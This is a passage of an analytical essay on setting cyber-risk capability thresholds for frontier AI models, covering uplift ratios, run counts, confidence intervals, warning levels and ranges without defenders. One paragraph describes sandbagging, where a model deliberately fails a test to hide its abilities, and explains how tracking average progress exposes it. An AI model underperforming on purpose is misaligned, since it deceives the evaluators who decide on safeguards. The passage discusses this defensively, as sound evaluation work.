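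Measuring uplift as a ratio gives a different result from measuring it in percentage points. The person who can do only step 6 always fails alone, so the uplift ratio is infinite with either model and exceeds any threshold. Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest dividing the pair's success rate by that of the person or the AI alone, whichever is higher. This ratio is 1 for B, because the person adds nothing to its 30%, and infinite for A, because neither A nor the person can finish alone. It shows whether the pair is more dangerous than either alone, but a low value doesn't mean that the model is safe.

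### A common threshold for cyber risk

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed a minimum threshold for all frontier developers. A model would need stronger safeguards once its completion rate on The Last Ones is "distinguishable from zero". Each run would have 100 million tokens, and evaluators would fix the scaffold and the number of runs in advance. This threshold is the lowest of several levels, and the higher ones would cover finding real vulnerabilities and breaking into hardened networks without human help.

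The authors chose zero as the cut-off because any other would be easier to dispute. They also see the first completions in 2026 as a real change in what models could do. They note that OpenAI and the UK institute treated that level of ability as important at the time.

Two releases in April 2026 show what a common rule would change. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High and introduced safeguards and a restricted access programme. Claude Mythos Preview did better on the range, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. The proposed rule would have required stronger safeguards for both models.

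Anterola and colleagues support the proposal by estimating expected harm. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and divide this among ten types of attack. For each type, they calculate expected harm as Murray and colleagues do, first without AI and then with a model as capable as Mythos Preview. They assume that AI increases the number of attacks and helps less skilled attackers succeed more often, but doesn't change the harm from each success.

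The result is about $68 billion of additional harm a year if the model is available to the public. The paper compares this with $1 billion, the damage figure in California's SB 53. To keep additional harm below $1 billion, a developer would have to reduce dangerous use to about 1.5% of its level under public access. Even if cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year, the same calculation gives nearly $14 billion of additional harm.

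The paper stresses that most of the inputs are its own unverified estimates. Its total also adds up many attacks over a year, whereas SB 53 refers to a single incident. The total leaves out AI's benefits to defenders, but about $18 billion of it would remain even if all the harm from phishing, basic malware and similar attacks were removed.

That remainder matters because those simpler attacks make up 73% of the total, and The Last Ones doesn't test them. For more advanced attacks, the authors take the chance of success from the range, where the later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 60% of runs with no defenders present. When they instead multiplied the success rates for each stage of a ransomware attack, they got about 8%. The two scenarios differ, but a gap that large makes the dollar figure a weak basis for a threshold. Anterola and colleagues say the rule doesn't depend on that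 figure, and the change from no completions to some is the better argument.

### The number of runs decides the result

To keep one noisy run from deciding the outcome, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval to be above zero. However, this doesn't have the effect they want. With one success in *n* runs, the lower end of the 95% interval is

1 − 0.975^(1/*n*)

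The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 0.25% if a model completes the range once in ten runs, and 0.04% if it does so once in 60. It is above zero for any number of runs, because a model with no chance of completing the range would never complete it.

A model therefore triggers the rule if it completes the task at least once in *n* runs, and the probability of that is its pass@k with *k* = *n*.

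| True completion rate | Triggers in 10 runs | Triggers in 30 runs | Triggers in 60 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 45% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 95% |
| 10% | 65% | 96% | almost 100% |
| 30% | 97% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The proposal requires developers to fix the number of runs in advance but doesn't specify the number. Two developers with equally capable models could follow the rule and get different answers by choosing different numbers. A developer that wanted to avoid the safeguards would choose a small number, since each extra run can only make the rule more likely to trigger.

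One success shows that a model can complete the range, but not that it does so often. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives a formula for how strongly one success favours a higher success rate over a lower one. Exactly one success in ten runs is almost three times as likely if the true rate is 15% than if it is 30%, so it is evidence for 15% over 30%. This matters if the safeguards are meant for models that succeed regularly, but not if the threshold is about whether the model can do the task at all.

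One way to fix the rule is to require the lower end of the interval to be above 5% instead of zero. That takes at least three completions in ten runs, or eight in 60. A single lucky success would no longer trigger the rule, but ten runs would be far too few. A model with a true success rate of 20% would fail to trigger the rule 68% of the time with ten runs, compared with 7% with 60.

A better solution is to require safeguards unless the tests rule out a completion rate above 5%. At 95% confidence, a model would have to fail 59 times in a row to be exempt. OpenAI applied a similar standard to Astra in August 2026, when it tightened its controls because it couldn't rule out the Critical level.

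Under this rule, a developer that wants an exemption has a reason to run more tests. Running 59 tests would cost about $5,000 at the earlier estimate of $85 per run for Claude Opus 4.6, which is very little for a frontier developer. However, a model with a true completion rate of only 1% would still fail to get an exemption 45% of the time. If evaluators planned 93 runs and allowed one completion, the chance of this would fall to 24% with the same level of confidence, and the runs would cost about $7,900.

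### Partial progress as a warning

How cautious a threshold should be depends on what it triggers. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. Gekker and colleagues point out that overly strict tests can restrict useful models and lead people to distrust the tests by the time a real danger appears.

Suppose missing a danger is *R* times as bad as a false alarm. Acting is worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1/(1 + *R*). If *R* is 20, this threshold is about 5%, and if the two errors are equally bad, it is 50%. Weak evidence is enough to justify extra testing, because a false alarm would do little harm, but delaying a release for months needs stronger evidence because a false alarm would do much more.

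This is a good reason to use two levels, with average steps as a warning and completions as the threshold. The table applies this design to The Last Ones, with a warning at an average of ten steps and the threshold at one completion. The figures are from Anterola and colleagues, except for Mythos Preview's completions. Their paper combines the average steps of Mythos Preview's first version with the six completions of a later version, so the table uses the first version's three completions.

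| Model | Release | Average steps | Completions | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 | warning |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 | warning |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 | warning |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 | threshold |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 | threshold |

A warning at 10 steps would have come five months before the first completion, and one at 16 steps only two months before. The right level depends on how long a developer needs to prepare safeguards. A good level is easy to choose in hindsight, but a new range would have no history to base the choice on.

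The warning has to lead to specific tests. For Model A, evaluators could raise the token budget, start many runs at step 6, and have a person with the missing skill take over at that step. The first two tests would show whether A can finish by itself, and the third would show how much it helps someone else. Similarly, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to predict uplift from cheap benchmark scores, and saving new trials for spot checks and models whose predicted uplift is too high. This requires more trials than researchers have run, and the prediction will fail once models reach the maximum score on the benchmarks.

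The threshold also has to apply to models that never set off the warning. If evaluators set the warning at four steps and checked for completions only in models above it, they would miss Model B, which averages 3.2 steps. They should therefore record both scores for every model.

Recording both the completion rate and the average number of steps completed also makes it harder for a model to hide its abilities. Vaccaro and colleagues mention sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. A model that completed 31 of 32 steps on every run and then failed on purpose would have a completion rate of zero but an average of 31 steps. To keep that average below a warning level of ten, it would have to hide most of what it can do.

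### Who chooses the test?

Developers can influence a result through their choice of token budget, scaffold, model version and number of runs. Anterola and colleagues fix the budget because raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. A fixed budget makes models comparable, but the test won't stay realistic if tokens become cheaper and attackers can afford longer runs. Setting the budget in dollars and updating the number of tokens as prices change would solve this problem, but it would make scores from different years harder to compare.

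Another reason to fix the rule before seeing the results is statistical. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues warn that their guarantees no longer hold in their original form if someone chooses the number of tests or the pass rule afterwards. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that government AI institutes keep a secure register of planned trials and have independent experts review the methods before data collection begins. The plan should also cover runs that fail for technical reasons. Otherwise, a developer could exclude an inconvenient success by blaming it on an infrastructure fault.

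An outside evaluator could check the proposed threshold by running the range, but would find it much harder to check a developer's claim that its access controls keep criminals out. Anterola and colleagues say checking that claim would require data on fake identities, stolen accounts and ways around the model's safeguards. They also note that no authority can currently enforce a shared threshold.

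### When models outgrow the range

Gekker and colleagues advise designers to estimate how long a set of tests will stay useful. Within a few months, the number of models that had completed The Last Ones, a network-takeover test, rose from zero to several. The test can still show that a new model needs the minimum safeguards, because taking over a network remains dangerous however many models can do it. But it can't show which of the leading models need stricter safeguards.

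Zero Energy could have served as the next level. Constantin reports that the UK institute thinks the two Astra models' results there support OpenAI's rating of both as Critical. A threshold based on completing this range would therefore have led to the same rating as OpenAI's assessment, but with no advance notice.

Developers need the next range before the current one becomes too easy for models. The UK institute took five months to build Zero Energy, about as long as the gap between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview. A threshold tied to a single range could be out of date before a replacement range is ready, so the policy should also specify who chooses the replacement and how hard it should be.

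### What if the range has no defenders?

The Last Ones has no active defenders, so the meaning of a completion depends on which targets a policy is about. One completion is close to the real threat if the policy is about small businesses with poor security, but it is more like a warning than proof that the model is dangerous if the policy is about attacks on well-protected companies.

Sperisen and colleagues recommend testing against active defenders, partly because models may soon solve all the undefended tests. Gekker and colleagues' example shows how evaluators might set a threshold for such tests. They imagine a policy about employees who attack critical infrastructure, and suggest testing whether the model can spread through a network and cause damage 10% of the time. The test could use the same security products as that infrastructure.

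Adding defenders changes how many runs are needed to test a threshold. Suppose a model completes a range in 80% of runs without defenders, and defenders stop half of the attacks that would have succeeded. Its completion rate is then 40%, and ten runs would almost certainly include a success. If the defenders stop 95% of those attacks, the rate falls to 4%, and the chance of at least one success is 34% in ten runs and 91% in 60.
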